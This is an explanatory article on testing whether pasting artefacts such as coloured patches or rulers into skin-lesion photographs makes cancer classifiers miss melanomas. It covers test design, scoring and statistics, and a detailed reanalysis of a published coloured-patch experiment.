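# Artefact insertion tests: can an added mark make a medical classifier miss a cancer?

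## What is an artefact insertion test, and why might an artefact make a cancer look benign to a classifier?

In an artefact insertion test, an experimenter adds an artefact to images of confirmed cancers and compares how a trained classifier labels them before and after. An *artefact* is anything visible in a medical image that is not part of the patient's anatomy or disease, such as a ruler, an ink mark or a sticker. The classifier is a program that sorts medical images into categories such as "benign" and "malignant". A change of label from malignant to benign counts as a *flip*.

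A photograph of a melanoma, a form of skin cancer, might also show a small coloured sticker on the skin next to it. A dermatologist would ignore the sticker, but a classifier might not if its training images had such stickers only beside harmless moles. It could then classify the melanoma as benign, even though it would classify the same melanoma as malignant without the sticker.

### From photograph to verdict

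The photographs in this example come from dermoscopy. The dermatologist Alon Scope explains in *Principles for Melanoma Diagnosis Learned From the Study of Nevi in Children* that dermoscopy magnifies a lesion (here, any abnormal spot on the skin) and shows structures beneath the surface that the naked eye cannot see. Artefacts get into these images easily. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) lists hair, dark corners, gel borders, gel bubbles, ruler markings, ink markings and patches. The patches are coloured adhesive markers on the skin near the lesion, like the sticker in the example.

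A classifier turns the pixels of such an image into a *malignancy score* between 0 and 1. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, used VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, with two outputs that add up to one, the probability that the lesion is malignant and the probability that it is benign. The output counts as "malignant" if the score is above a *decision threshold*, which Nauta and colleagues set at 0.4, below the midpoint of 0.5, to catch more cancers.

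A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of cancers it labels malignant, and the cancers it misses are *false negatives*. Its *specificity* is the share of benign cases it labels benign, and the rest are *false positives*. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. On images held out of training, Nauta and colleagues' classifier had a sensitivity of 0.902 and a specificity of 0.750, so it missed about one cancer in ten and labelled one benign lesion in four malignant.

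### How a shortcut forms

Training adjusts a classifier's weights so that its scores match the labels on the training images as closely as possible. This process cannot distinguish signs of disease from other features that happen to accompany a label. A *shortcut* is a feature the classifier has learned to use that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

The public image archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), one of the main sources of training data for skin cancer classifiers, contains such a feature. Nauta and colleagues retrieved 21,804 images from it, which divide as follows.

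| | With a coloured patch | Without a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8,973 | 10,325 |
| Malignant | 0 | 2,506 |

The number of images depends on the download. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports 2,282 cancerous and 19,372 non-cancerous images, again with patches in half of the non-cancerous ones.

Within this archive, a patch is extremely strong evidence that an image is benign. Cancers appear in 11.5% of all the images, 19.5% of those without a patch and none of those with one. The patch is therefore a *benign-associated artefact*, one that appears mostly or only with benign cases in the training data. (A *malignant-associated artefact* appears mostly with cancers.) A patch is also easy to detect because it is a large, sharp-edged area of strong, even colour, whereas the visual differences between a melanoma and an odd-looking mole are subtle. Nauta and colleagues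 kept the feature-extracting layers of a ready-made VGG16 unchanged and adapted only the final classification layers. The network already responded to colour and shape, so learning the shortcut presumably took little more than giving weight to those responses.

The classifier cannot recognise every benign lesion by its patch, because more than half of the benign images lack one. It has to use other features to separate the 10,325 patch-free benign lesions from the 2,506 cancers, and many of those features may be real evidence about the lesion. The training data don't determine how the classifier will label an image that shows both a patch and the signs of a melanoma.

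A simplified model makes the problem visible. Suppose that the classifier computes the log-odds of malignancy as a sum:

log-odds(malignant) = *s* + *c* · *a*

Here *s* stands for everything else in the image, *a* is 1 if there is a patch and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the weight that training gives to the patch. Every training image with a patch is benign, so a more negative *c* improves the fit on all 8,973 of them and has no effect on the others, where *a* is 0. No finite value of *c* is therefore the best one, and training keeps lowering *c* for as long as it runs. Only stopping early or penalising large weights limits how far *c* falls.

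Suppose the patch weight *c* has reached −3. A melanoma with a score of 0.90 has log-odds of about 2.2. Adding a patch lowers the log-odds to −0.8, which is a score of 0.31, so with a threshold of 0.4 the classification changes from malignant to benign. This model is only a simplification, because VGG16 is not additive and has no separate input for patches. But in both cases the training data lacks melanomas with patches, because the archive contained none. Such images would have increased the training loss for an extreme weight.

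### Where the patches came from

Creswell, Pouplin and Bharath (2018), in *Denoising Adversarial Autoencoders*, give the most direct account of where the patches came from. When they used the archive, it held nearly 14,000 images, of which more than 9,000 showed benign lesions in children. They report that these children's images contained "colour-coded identifier patches". They considered the images unsuitable for training with the patches and cropped them out, noting that such patches were unlikely to appear in real-world encounters.

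The ISIC Archive's own records support this. They list a collection of 9,251 images, dated February 2015 and described as "Moles in children". All its lesions were judged benign based on clinical assessment, a lack of change over repeated imaging, or both. An entrant in the 2017 ISIC classification challenge seems to have found the same material. Its paper, *RECOD Titans at ISIC Challenge 2017* (2017), mentions a "suspiciously large cluster" of benign images in the archive, all from patients with a recorded age of 15.

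The probable source is the Study of Nevi (moles) in Children, or SONIC. Scope reports that the study recruited pupils aged 11 to 14 from all schools in the district of Framingham, Massachusetts, and followed a subset of their moles by dermoscopy until the age of 17. The recorded age of 15 falls within that range, and a follow-up study of this kind would produce diagnoses based on repeat images that show no change. The link is still an inference from these matching details, because Scope's account of SONIC doesn't mention stickers or the archive.

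The purpose of the patches is also uncertain. Nauta and colleagues call them colour calibration charts, while Creswell and colleagues call them identifiers. Identifiers would make sense in a study that had to find the same moles again years later. The purpose makes no difference to the classifier, because the patches are associated with the benign label either way.

If the children's study is the source, the zero in the table was almost inevitable. Scope notes that melanoma is rare in the first two decades of life, so a marker used only in a study of schoolchildren would almost always appear with benign moles. The cancers in the archive came from other sources and did not have the marker.

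Because of this origin, patched images differ from unpatched ones in more than the patch. Children's moles tend to have different patterns from adults' moles. At age 11, 34% of the moles on the backs of SONIC participants had a globular pattern under dermoscopy and 11% had a reticular (net-like) one. Among patients in their thirties, according to figures that Scope cites, 61% of moles on the trunk were reticular and 20% were globular. A classifier that separates patched images from cancers may therefore be using the patch, the pattern of a child's mole, or both, and we can't tell which from its accuracy on those images.

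### How much the surroundings of a lesion give away

*(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) gives reason to doubt that a collection is safe just because it has no conspicuous artefacts such as coloured patches. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues tested whether a classifier could still learn to recognise melanomas after they had removed the melanoma from the picture.

They used 2,594 images from the ISIC archive and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection, and trained the same network design on four versions of them, each with less information than the last. The first version was the ordinary image. In the second, they blacked out every pixel inside the lesion, which left its silhouette. In the third, they covered the silhouette with a black rectangle to hide the shape of the border. In the fourth, they enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250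 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, about 70% of the area, to hide the lesion's size. They altered the training and test images in the same way at each stage.

They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. Guessing gives 50%. Performance fell as they removed more information, but even with the largest rectangle it remained "much better than chance". As a check, they repeated the procedure with completely black images and got 50%. The effect also held when they trained on the ISIC images and tested on the Atlas, so the two collections may well share some of their cues, and testing on a second dataset may not reveal that a classifier relies on them.

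Bissoto and colleagues also point out that the networks that could not see the lesion beat the 67% that 157 German dermatologists had scored on a published benchmark. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images. The Atlas, as a teaching collection, also seems to contain unusually clear cases, since a seven-point checklist that physicians apply by hand reached 91.7% on it. The rectangles did not completely hide lesion size either, because a lesion too big for the standard rectangle received a bigger one. The comparison with guessing is more reliable, and the networks' advantage over guessing is hard to explain without cues outside the lesion.

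The 2019 experiment did not establish what those cues were. In a follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), the group annotated seven artefacts by hand, including coloured patches, to try to find them.

These results have a more basic limit as evidence about missed cancers. The networks trained on images without lesions, so their success shows only that the surroundings carry information about the label. A classifier trained on complete images can also use the lesion, and may rely on the surroundings heavily or hardly at all. Finding out requires testing that particular classifier on images in which the surroundings change and the lesion stays the same.

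### Why a held-out test cannot reveal the danger

Developers normally estimate a classifier's performance on a held-out test set of images that they set aside before training. Nauta and colleagues split their images at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. This standard practice guards against a classifier that has merely memorised its training images, but not against one that relies on a shortcut found throughout the archive.

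This is because no cancer in the archive has a patch, as the empty cell in the table shows, so none of the 492 cancers in the test set has one. The sensitivity of 0.902 is therefore an estimate only for cancers without patches. The true sensitivity for cancers with patches could be anything from 0 to 1 without changing the reported figure. Repeating the random split would not help, and neither would a test set ten times as large from the same source.

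Patched images also raise the classifier's measured specificity, which fell from 0.750 to 0.537 when Nauta and colleagues left them out of the test set. The classifier had correctly identified 99.9% of the patched benign images, which make up nearly half of all benign images. Nauta and colleagues suspect that patches tend to occur in images that are easier to recognise as benign, so the moles themselves may explain some of this accuracy. Even so, a developer who saw only the overall figures would have seen good sensitivity and tolerable specificity, with no sign of a problem.

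Gómez-Martínez and colleagues point out that three widely used public image collections, ISIC-2019, PH2 and Derm7pt, come with diagnoses but no artefact labels. Someone therefore has to find the artefact by looking through the images and count how often it occurs with each diagnosis.

Since the data contain no malignant lesions with coloured patches beside them, the experimenter has to create such images. The experimenter could photograph real melanomas with stickers beside them, but Nauta and colleagues chose the easier method of editing existing images. They cut coloured patches out of benign photographs and pasted them into malignant ones, and the classifier's sensitivity fell to 0.191.

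### The principle behind the test

An insertion test is based on the requirement that a classifier's verdict should not change when only something irrelevant in the image changes. This property is called *counterfactual invariance*. It is "counterfactual" because the test compares the original image with one that could have been taken but wasn't, with the same lesion, skin and light but an added sticker. If *f* is the malignancy score, *x* the original image and *x*⁺ the image with the artefact, strict invariance requires *f*(*x*⁺) = *f*(*x*).

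When testing for missed cancers, a weaker form of invariance is enough, in which the scores before and after insertion fall on the same side of the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, a melanoma whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.45 violates strict invariance by a wide margin but is still classified as malignant. A drop from 0.41 to 0.39 is much smaller, but it changes the classification to benign.

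In the archive, the patch is associated with benign lesions, so training rewards a classifier for using it. We judge the patch irrelevant because we know that these stickers neither prevent melanomas nor result from their absence, which no statistic computed from the archive can show.

The patch may be a stand-in for age, which is legitimate evidence. Dermatologists take age into account, and a mole on a 12-year-old is less likely to be a melanoma. If coloured patches only ever appeared on children, a classifier that treated them as a sign of youth would make few mistakes because of them. But a patch on an adult does not make cancer less likely, and Nauta and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that patches will stay confined to benign lesions in future practice. An insertion test measures only how the classifier responds when a melanoma and a patch appear together, not how often that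 would happen.

The requirement applies only if nothing but the irrelevant feature changes. A sticker pasted over the edge of a melanoma hides part of the evidence, so a lower score would not prove that the classifier relied on a shortcut.

Artefact insertion tests differ from the "insertion" and "deletion" scores that researchers use to evaluate how well a heat map explains a classifier's output. To compute those scores, researchers restore or erase an image's pixels in the order of importance that the heat map assigns to them.

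### Insertion, removal and the direction of the error

In the reverse comparison, a *removal test*, the experimenter removes an artefact from an image, usually by *inpainting*, which fills the chosen region with plausible generated pixels, here healthy skin. Whether the artefact appeared with benign or malignant cases in training determines which test can reveal missed cancers.

| | Benign-associated artefact (e.g. coloured patch) | Malignant-associated artefact (e.g. ruler) |
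|---|---|---|
| **Insertion** | Add it to cancers. A change from malignant to benign exposes **false negatives**. | Add it to benign lesions. A change from benign to malignant exposes false positives. |
| **Removal** | Take it out of benign images. A change from benign to malignant exposes false positives. | Take it out of images of cancers. A change from malignant to benign exposes **false negatives**. |

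Which test can reveal missed cancers depends on the artefact. For a coloured patch, the test is insertion, because the concern is that adding a patch will change a correct malignant verdict to benign. For a ruler, the test is removal, because the classifier may rely on the ruler to detect cancer. Clinicians may well be more likely to measure a lesion that already looks worrying, so a classifier trained on their images could learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. It would then call some cancers malignant partly because of the ruler, and might miss the same cancers in images without one, such as a hurried snapshot.

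Nauta and colleagues found a hint of this effect by accident. To check that inpainting itself did no harm, they filled in random regions of patch-free images. In a small number of cases, the malignancy score dropped when the filled region covered ruler markings. They note that rulers appear more often with malignant lesions in the ISIC data. These few outliers are what we would expect from an artefact associated with malignancy, but they do not amount to a removal test.

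Inserting an artefact associated with malignancy leads to the opposite error. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) describes how researchers deliberately created this bias with surgical ink marks. They removed the benign images with marks from the training data and duplicated the malignant images with marks, to push the classifier towards false positives. An ink mark next to a harmless mole may then lead to an unnecessary biopsy. That is a real harm, but a test that detects this error doesn't show whether the classifier misses cancers.

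The archive contains cancers both with and without a ruler, so a developer who labels the rulers can compare sensitivity between the two groups in a normal test set. This comparison is imperfect because the lesions clinicians choose to measure probably differ from those they don't. Removing the ruler from an image avoids this problem because the lesion stays the same. The archive has no cancers with a coloured patch, so even the imperfect comparison is impossible for patches, and only insertion, not removal, can supply the missing cases.

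## How is an insertion test designed and scored?

An experimenter who builds an insertion test has to decide which artefact to add, how to edit it into the images, how to score the changes and how many cancers to include.

### Choosing the artefact

An artefact is worth testing if it accompanies one label more often than the other. Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, measure this with two ratios. The artefact ratio is the share of images in one class that show the artefact. The class ratio compares the two classes:

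class ratio = (share of malignant images with the artefact) / (share of benign images with the artefact)

A value near 1 means the artefact is about equally common in both classes. Values well above 1 indicate an artefact associated with malignant images, and values well below 1 indicate one associated with benign images. The first three rows below come from 2,001 benign and 2,000 malignant images that the group labelled by hand. The last row is calculated from Nauta and colleagues' counts for the ISIC archive.

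| Artefact | Benign images | Malignant images | Class ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.01 |
| Ruler | 21.1% | 29.3% | 1.39 |
| Hair | 47.9% | 43.4% | 0.91 |
| Coloured patch | 46.5% | 0% | 0 |

By this measure, the coloured patch is the obvious candidate for a test of missed cancers. The counts depend on imperfect human labelling. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros, 2022) reports a mean Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) of over 70% between annotators on a small subsample. Agreement was highest for rulers and lowest for a mixed category that included patches and ink.

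Counting also works only for artefacts that somebody has thought of. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, therefore looked for candidates using the classifier itself. For each image they computed an attribution map, a heat map of the pixels that contributed most to the score. They sorted the images and their maps into four groups by similarity and looked through each group. One group consisted mostly of images with black frames, and another of light-coloured lesions, very often with a ruler, so they chose frames and rulers as candidates for insertion.

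### Making the pairs

Nauta and colleagues cut their patches out of benign photographs with a segmentation algorithm that finds regions whose colour differs from average skin. These cut-outs keep the colours and edges found in the classifier's training images, which a disc drawn on a computer might not reproduce.

An insertion test needs several examples of each artefact. In 2022, Mikołajczyk and colleagues used five rulers, five frames and five examples of each of three kinds of hair, and inserted each of the 25 separately into every test image. For a classifier trained on real images, inserting a ruler changed an average of 81 of 7,530 verdicts. But the median was 29 and the standard deviation was 87, so the result depended heavily on which ruler they used. With only one ruler, they could have got a misleadingly low or high number by chance.

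If developers have tried to remove a shortcut by adding artefacts to the training images, the test needs artefacts that were not used in training. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues trained with six frames and tested with five others.

Inserted marks should match those in real images in position, size and number. In 2020, Mikołajczyk and colleagues added black frames in the same way to every image, but slightly varied the size, angle and position of the rulers. Size can even reverse the result, as in the 2022 experiment, where thin frames usually changed verdicts from malignant to benign and large frames usually did the opposite. An experimenter who places a patch near a lesion also has to check that it doesn't cover part of the lesion.

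The experimenter can paste the artefact in or have an image generator draw it. Pasting may leave hard edges or mismatched lighting, but every pixel outside the pasted area stays the same. A generator can produce a more natural picture, but it may also change other parts of the image. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, built a generator with seven controls, one for each diagnostic feature on a dermatologists' checklist. They turned up the control for pigmentation and had a separate network rate the resulting images. Its pigmentation rating rose by 3.2 standard deviations, but its rating for a different feature, a blue-whitish veil, rose by 7.2. If a classifier's verdict changed after such an edit, either feature could be the cause. The study edited signs of disease, not artefacts, but generating a sticker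 could also cause unintended changes.

The classifier then scores both versions. Its weights stay fixed, and both images go through the same resizing and colour adjustment. Random steps, such as random cropping, have to be turned off because they could change the score even without an artefact. The test involves no training, so it also works on a finished product that returns a score or at least a verdict.

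The experimenter should choose the decision threshold, the main measure and the pass mark before seeing any results. Rahman and colleagues wrote each pass rule into the program before the run that tested it, and they published the rule their method failed along with those it passed.

### Scoring the pairs

Let *n* be the number of malignant images tested, and let *f*(*x*ᵢ) and *f*(*x*ᵢ⁺) be the malignancy scores of image *i* before and after insertion. Two measures use these scores directly:

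mean absolute change = (1/*n*) · Σ |*f*(*x*ᵢ⁺) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)|

share of falling scores = (number of images with *f*(*x*ᵢ⁺) < *f*(*x*ᵢ)) / *n*

Nauta and colleagues report the mean absolute change in score, which measures the size of the response but not its direction. They also report the share of images whose scores fell, which gives only the direction, and the average fall among those images. None of these numbers depends on the decision threshold, so they don't measure how many cancers are missed.

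For that we need verdicts. Let *D* be the number of cancers that the classifier detects before insertion and *F* the number of flips. Let *R* be the number of reverse flips, cancers that the classifier misses before insertion and detects afterwards. Then:

overall flip rate = *F* / *n*

flip rate among detected cancers = *F* / *D*

net change in sensitivity = (*R* − *F*) / *n*

Here are ten invented melanomas, scored with and without a patch.

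| Melanoma | Score before | Score after | Verdict at threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | malignant both times |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.62 | malignant both times |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.30 | flip to benign |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.55 | malignant both times |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.45 | malignant both times |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.35 | flip to benign |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.25 | flip to benign |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.48 | malignant both times |
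| 9 | 0.35 | 0.52 | reverse flip |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.44 | reverse flip |

Seven of the ten scores fall, and the mean absolute change is 0.247. The classifier detects eight melanomas before insertion and seven after it, so sensitivity drops by 10 percentage points. After insertion, it misses three melanomas that it had detected before and detects two that it had missed. The drop in sensitivity therefore understates how many cancers the patch causes the classifier to miss.

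The overall flip rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. Among detected cancers it is 3 out of 8, or 37.5%, because melanomas 9 and 10 had no correct verdict to lose. The two rates are linked:

overall flip rate = sensitivity before insertion × flip rate among detected cancers

The overall flip rate can therefore never exceed the original sensitivity. A poor classifier may have a low overall flip rate only because it detected few cancers before the artefact was added. The flip rate among detected cancers is the better measure of the artefact's effect on correct results, while the overall rate gives the share of all tested cancers that the classifier misses only after the artefact is added.

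Both rates change with the threshold, even though the scores stay the same:

| Threshold | Sensitivity before → after | Flips | Reverse flips | Overall flip rate | Flip rate among detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% → 100% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 80% → 70% | 3 | 2 | 30% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 70% → 40% | 4 | 1 | 40% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 40% → 0% | 4 | 0 | 40% | 100% |

The patch appears harmless at a threshold of 0.2, although it shifts the scores as much as it does at 0.75. A real classifier with such a low threshold would probably label many benign moles malignant. When the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the overall flip rate stays at 40%, but the rate among detected cancers rises from 57% to 100%.

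A flip rate is hard to interpret without the threshold used to calculate it. The most relevant threshold is the one the classifier uses in practice, and flip rates at a few neighbouring values show how much the result depends on that choice. If the flip rate is low but the mean absolute change is large, the classifier still responds to the artefact, which could cause missed cancers if the threshold is later changed.

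### How many cancers the test needs

Ten cancers say very little about cancers in general. The usual statistical test for paired verdicts is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose verdict changed. If the artefact had no net effect, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

χ² = (*F* − *R*)² / (*F* + *R*)

The experimenter compares it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom or, when few verdicts changed, calculates the coin-toss probability exactly.

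If a larger test on 100 cancers gave the same proportions as the table at threshold 0.4, there would be 30 flips and 20 reverse flips. Sensitivity would drop from 80% to 70%, χ² would be 2.0, and the exact p-value would be about 0.20, which most researchers would not call significant. Another classifier might have the same drop in sensitivity from 10 flips and no reverse flips, which gives an exact p-value of 0.002. A test that treated the images before and after insertion as two unrelated groups of 100 would give a p-value of about 0.10 for both classifiers.

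McNemar's test checks whether flips outnumber reverse flips, so a non-significant result doesn't show that flips are rare. The classifier with the non-significant result newly missed 30 cancers, three times as many as the other classifier. A confidence interval for the flip rate is closer to what a developer needs to know. With 30 flips among 80 detected cancers, the rate is 37.5%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 48%.

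The interval matters even more when a test finds no flips at all. Suppose the true flip rate among detected cancers is *p*. The probability of seeing no flips in *D* detected cancers is (1 − *p*)^*D*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*D* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *D* ≈ 3 / *D*

This is the "rule of three". With no flips in 30 detected cancers, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. To exclude a rate above 1%, the experimenter needs about 300 detected cancers without a flip, which means testing about 333 cancers if the classifier's sensitivity is 0.9. A single flip raises the bound to roughly 4.7 / *D*, so excluding a rate above 1% would take about 475 detected cancers.

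These figures assume that the cancers are independent. Pasting 25 artefacts into each of 50 detected cancers produces 1,250 pairs, but only 50 independent cancers. If none of the pairs flips, the upper bound on the share of cancers that these artefacts can flip is 3/50, or 6%. Several photographs of the same lesion count as one cancer. The bound applies only to cancers and artefacts like those in the test.

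### Counterfactual bias insertion

Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch described an early version of the method in a 2020 paper and called it counterfactual bias insertion. They argued that removing artefacts cleanly is very difficult and that adding them is easier. Their DenseNet121 classifier had an AUC of 0.869. They tested the effects of adding a black frame, ruler marks and a red circle, using 884 randomly selected images for each. Red circles do not occur in the skin image collections they considered, so the red circle served as a comparison that the classifier could not have learned from those collections.

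Black frames had by far the largest effect. They changed the scores of malignant images by 31 percentage points on average and those of benign images by 32. At a threshold of 0.5, the number of benign images that the classifier called malignant rose from 31 to 228. Mikołajczyk and colleagues describe this as 197 switched verdicts, or 22% of 884. But 197 is the net increase, so more images switched to malignant if the frame also changed some of the original 31 to benign. The denominator is also uncertain, because the paper describes the 884 as malignant and benign lesions but reports the rise for benign ones. These errors are false positives, as we would expect from an artefact associated with malignancy.

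The ruler result is more relevant to missed cancers. Rulers changed the scores of malignant images by only 2.21 percentage points on average, about the same as the red circles (2.27), but the largest change was 22 points. In a few cases the verdict changed from malignant to benign, though the paper does not report how many.

An average change of 2.21 points could arise in very different ways. Every malignant image might move by about 2 points, in which case only cancers already close to the threshold could flip. Or one image in ten might move by 22 points while the rest don't move, in which case a cancer with a score of 0.70 could drop below the 0.5 threshold. The average alone doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a test for missed cancers has to count the flips.

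The 2022 experiment counted changed verdicts separately for each direction. Its test set had 1,021 malignant and 6,509 benign images. On average, adding a ruler changed 76 verdicts from malignant to benign and 5 from benign to malignant. The 76 equal about 7% of the number of malignant images, but some may be benign lesions that the classifier had wrongly called malignant, because the method compares verdicts without considering the diagnosis. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of malignant verdicts that are correct, fell only from 92.0% to 88.6%. Dense hair had a similar effect, with 90 changes to benign and 19 to malignant.

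These ruler flips are surprising because rulers were more common among malignant images, so an added ruler should raise the malignancy score if it has any effect. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 with three network designs. With one of these, EfficientNet-B2, adding rulers changed 2.3% of all verdicts, and 97% of those changes were towards benign. The caption of their results table swaps the two directions, but the column headings agree with the paper's account of the frames. The paper describes rulers as associated with the benign class, although its own counts show an association with the malignant class.

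Neither experiment explains the discrepancy. "Ruler" may be too broad a category, since one style of ruler could be common in benign images even if rulers in general are not. The pasted rulers may also have covered parts of some lesions. Whatever the reason, a class ratio above 1 does not rule out an artefact as a cause of missed cancers. A developer can use the ratio to decide what to test first, but has to run the insertion test to find out which way predictions flip.

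### Varying the dose

All these experiments compare an image with an artefact to the same image without one. In *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021) instead added artefacts in increasing amounts. They tested six kinds of image defect: blur, motion blur, a shift towards red, a shift towards blue, and changes in brightness and saturation. A single number controlled the amount of each defect, which they set at four levels. They did not paste in any objects. They cropped out the coloured discs in ISIC archive images where they could, because their networks had learned to use the discs as cues in early experiments.

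They tested two network designs on two tasks, separating melanomas from other lesions and deciding between biopsy and follow-up. They controlled the amount of blur by changing the width of the blurring filter, measured in pixels. When one of the networks, Wide ResNet, was set to detect 84% of melanomas, its specificity changed as follows.

| Blur (pixels) | None | 1.00 | 2.17 | 3.33 | 4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
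| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

Petrie and colleagues tested blur at several levels. It did little harm at 1 pixel, became substantially harmful somewhere between 1 and 2 pixels, and did severe harm at 4.5 pixels. A test at only one level would not have shown where the damage becomes substantial. Changes in saturation made almost no difference at any level they tried. They marked a result as below average if the defect lowered performance by more than the gap between expert and average dermatologists in earlier research.

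The blur figures can't be converted into flip rates because they give the specificity at each level of blur with the sensitivity fixed at 84%. Holding the sensitivity constant means choosing a new threshold for each level. If blur lowers the scores of melanomas, a lower threshold still detects them but produces more false positives. A classifier in a clinic normally keeps the same threshold for sharp and blurred images, so the same fall in scores would make it miss cancers.

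A dose test for missed cancers would keep the threshold fixed and record the flip rate at each dose. With a coloured patch, the experimenter could vary its area, colour strength or distance from the lesion. Flips would be a minor concern if they occurred only with patches larger than any in real photographs. If a small, pale patch at the edge of the image also caused flips, many ordinary photographs could trigger the error.

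## What happened when coloured patches were added to images of skin cancers?

The evidence that an added mark can make a classifier miss a skin cancer comes mainly from a coloured-patch experiment that Nauta and colleagues published in December 2021. They pasted patches into photographs of cancers. They also removed patches from benign images to test how much the classifier had relied on them to classify those images correctly.

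### The classifier and the test images

Nauta and colleagues wanted a typical classifier rather than the best possible one, so they followed the training recipe that Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) had used in *Interpretations are Useful*, an earlier attempt to stop a network from relying on the same patches. They used VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, which extract visual features from the image, and three fully connected layers, which combine those features into a classification. They started with a pretrained version and trained only its final layers, in ten passes through the training images. They shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, the standard size for this network.

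The resulting classifier was somewhat weaker than the one it was modelled on. Its AUC on the full test set was 0.89, whereas Rieger and colleagues reported 0.93 for theirs.

Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into the 492 cancer images in the test set and discarded those in which a patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361. The classifier scored each remaining image with and without the patch, and the decision threshold was 0.4.

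### How many cancers the classifier stopped detecting

Without patches, the classifier detected 88.6% of the 361 cancers. With patches, it detected 19.1%. (The sensitivity of 0.902 that the paper gives for the same classifier refers to all 492 cancers in the test set.)

The malignancy score fell in 98.9% of the images, and the mean absolute change was 0.462. Among the images whose scores fell, the average fall was 0.466, so a cancer that lost this much needed an original score above 0.866 to stay above the threshold of 0.4. Nauta and colleagues remark that the classifier became very confident that many of the altered images were benign. Their scores were well below 0.4, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught most of the missed cancers.

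The paper gives proportions and no counts, but with 361 images each proportion fits only one whole number. A sensitivity of 0.886 means 320 detected cancers, and a sensitivity of 0.191 means 69. The paper also reports that 69.5% of the images crossed the decision threshold, which is 251 of 361. The number of detected cancers fell by exactly 251 as well, so every crossing must have gone from malignant to benign. The full set of verdicts can be rebuilt by arithmetic:

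| | Malignant with patch | Benign with patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malignant without patch** | 69 | 251 | 320 |
| **Benign without patch** | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| **Total** | 69 | 292 | 361 |

The overall flip rate is therefore 251 out of 361, or 69.5%. Among the cancers that the classifier had originally detected, it is 251 out of 320, or 78%.

Nauta and colleagues confuse these two rates in their results, where they describe the 69.5% as a share of the malignant images that the classifier had initially classified correctly. If that were true, about 222 of the 320 detected cancers would have been missed after the patches were added, leaving 98 detected and a sensitivity of 0.27. Their table gives 0.191, which fits only if the 69.5% is a share of all 361 malignant images. The error makes the effect on correctly detected cancers look smaller than it was.

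The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) is about 65% to 74% for the overall flip rate and about 74% to 83% for the rate among detected cancers. With 251 flips and no reverse flips, McNemar's χ² is 251, so chance is not a serious explanation for the drop. But the intervals account only for the chance selection of cancers in the test set, and they treat the 361 images as 361 separate cancers. They leave out the variation from retraining the network, using other patches or taking the cancers from another source, which may well be larger.

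### What happened when patches were removed from benign images

The removal test used the benign test images that already had a patch. The paper does not report how many there were, but 20% of the archive's 8,973 patched images is about 1,800.

Nauta and colleagues filled in the patches with an inpainting network that other researchers had pretrained on photographs of celebrities' faces. They trained it further on skin images without patches, by blanking out random ellipses near the edges and having the network restore them. They reused the patch outlines that Rieger and colleagues had published, but found that some left a rim of the patch visible. The network might have continued the rim's colour and redrawn the patch, so they widened the outlines before filling them.

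Here are the results of the two tests side by side. "Similarity" is the median structural similarity between the original and altered images, where 1 means identical.

| | Patch added to cancers | Patch removed from benign images |
|---|---|---|
| Score moved towards the wrong verdict | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Mean absolute change in score | 0.462 | 0.268 |
| Correct verdicts before → after | 88.6% → 19.1% | 99.9% → 78.8% |
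| Images that changed verdict | 69.5% | 21.1% |
| Similarity | 0.925 | 0.906 |

With the patch in place, the classifier gave these benign images scores very close to zero. Without it, specificity fell from 0.999 to 0.788, and the classifier's label changed from benign to malignant for about one image in five.

Inpainting itself is an unlikely cause. When Nauta and colleagues inpainted random regions of images that had no patch, most scores barely changed, and the small shifts were slightly more often towards benign. Sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870 and specificity rose from 0.537 to 0.559. Removing a patch shifted the scores much further, and towards malignant.

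### How far the patches inflated the reported performance

The classifier's specificity was 0.750 on the full test set but fell to 0.537 when the patched images were excluded, so it wrongly flagged nearly half of the benign lesions that had no patch.

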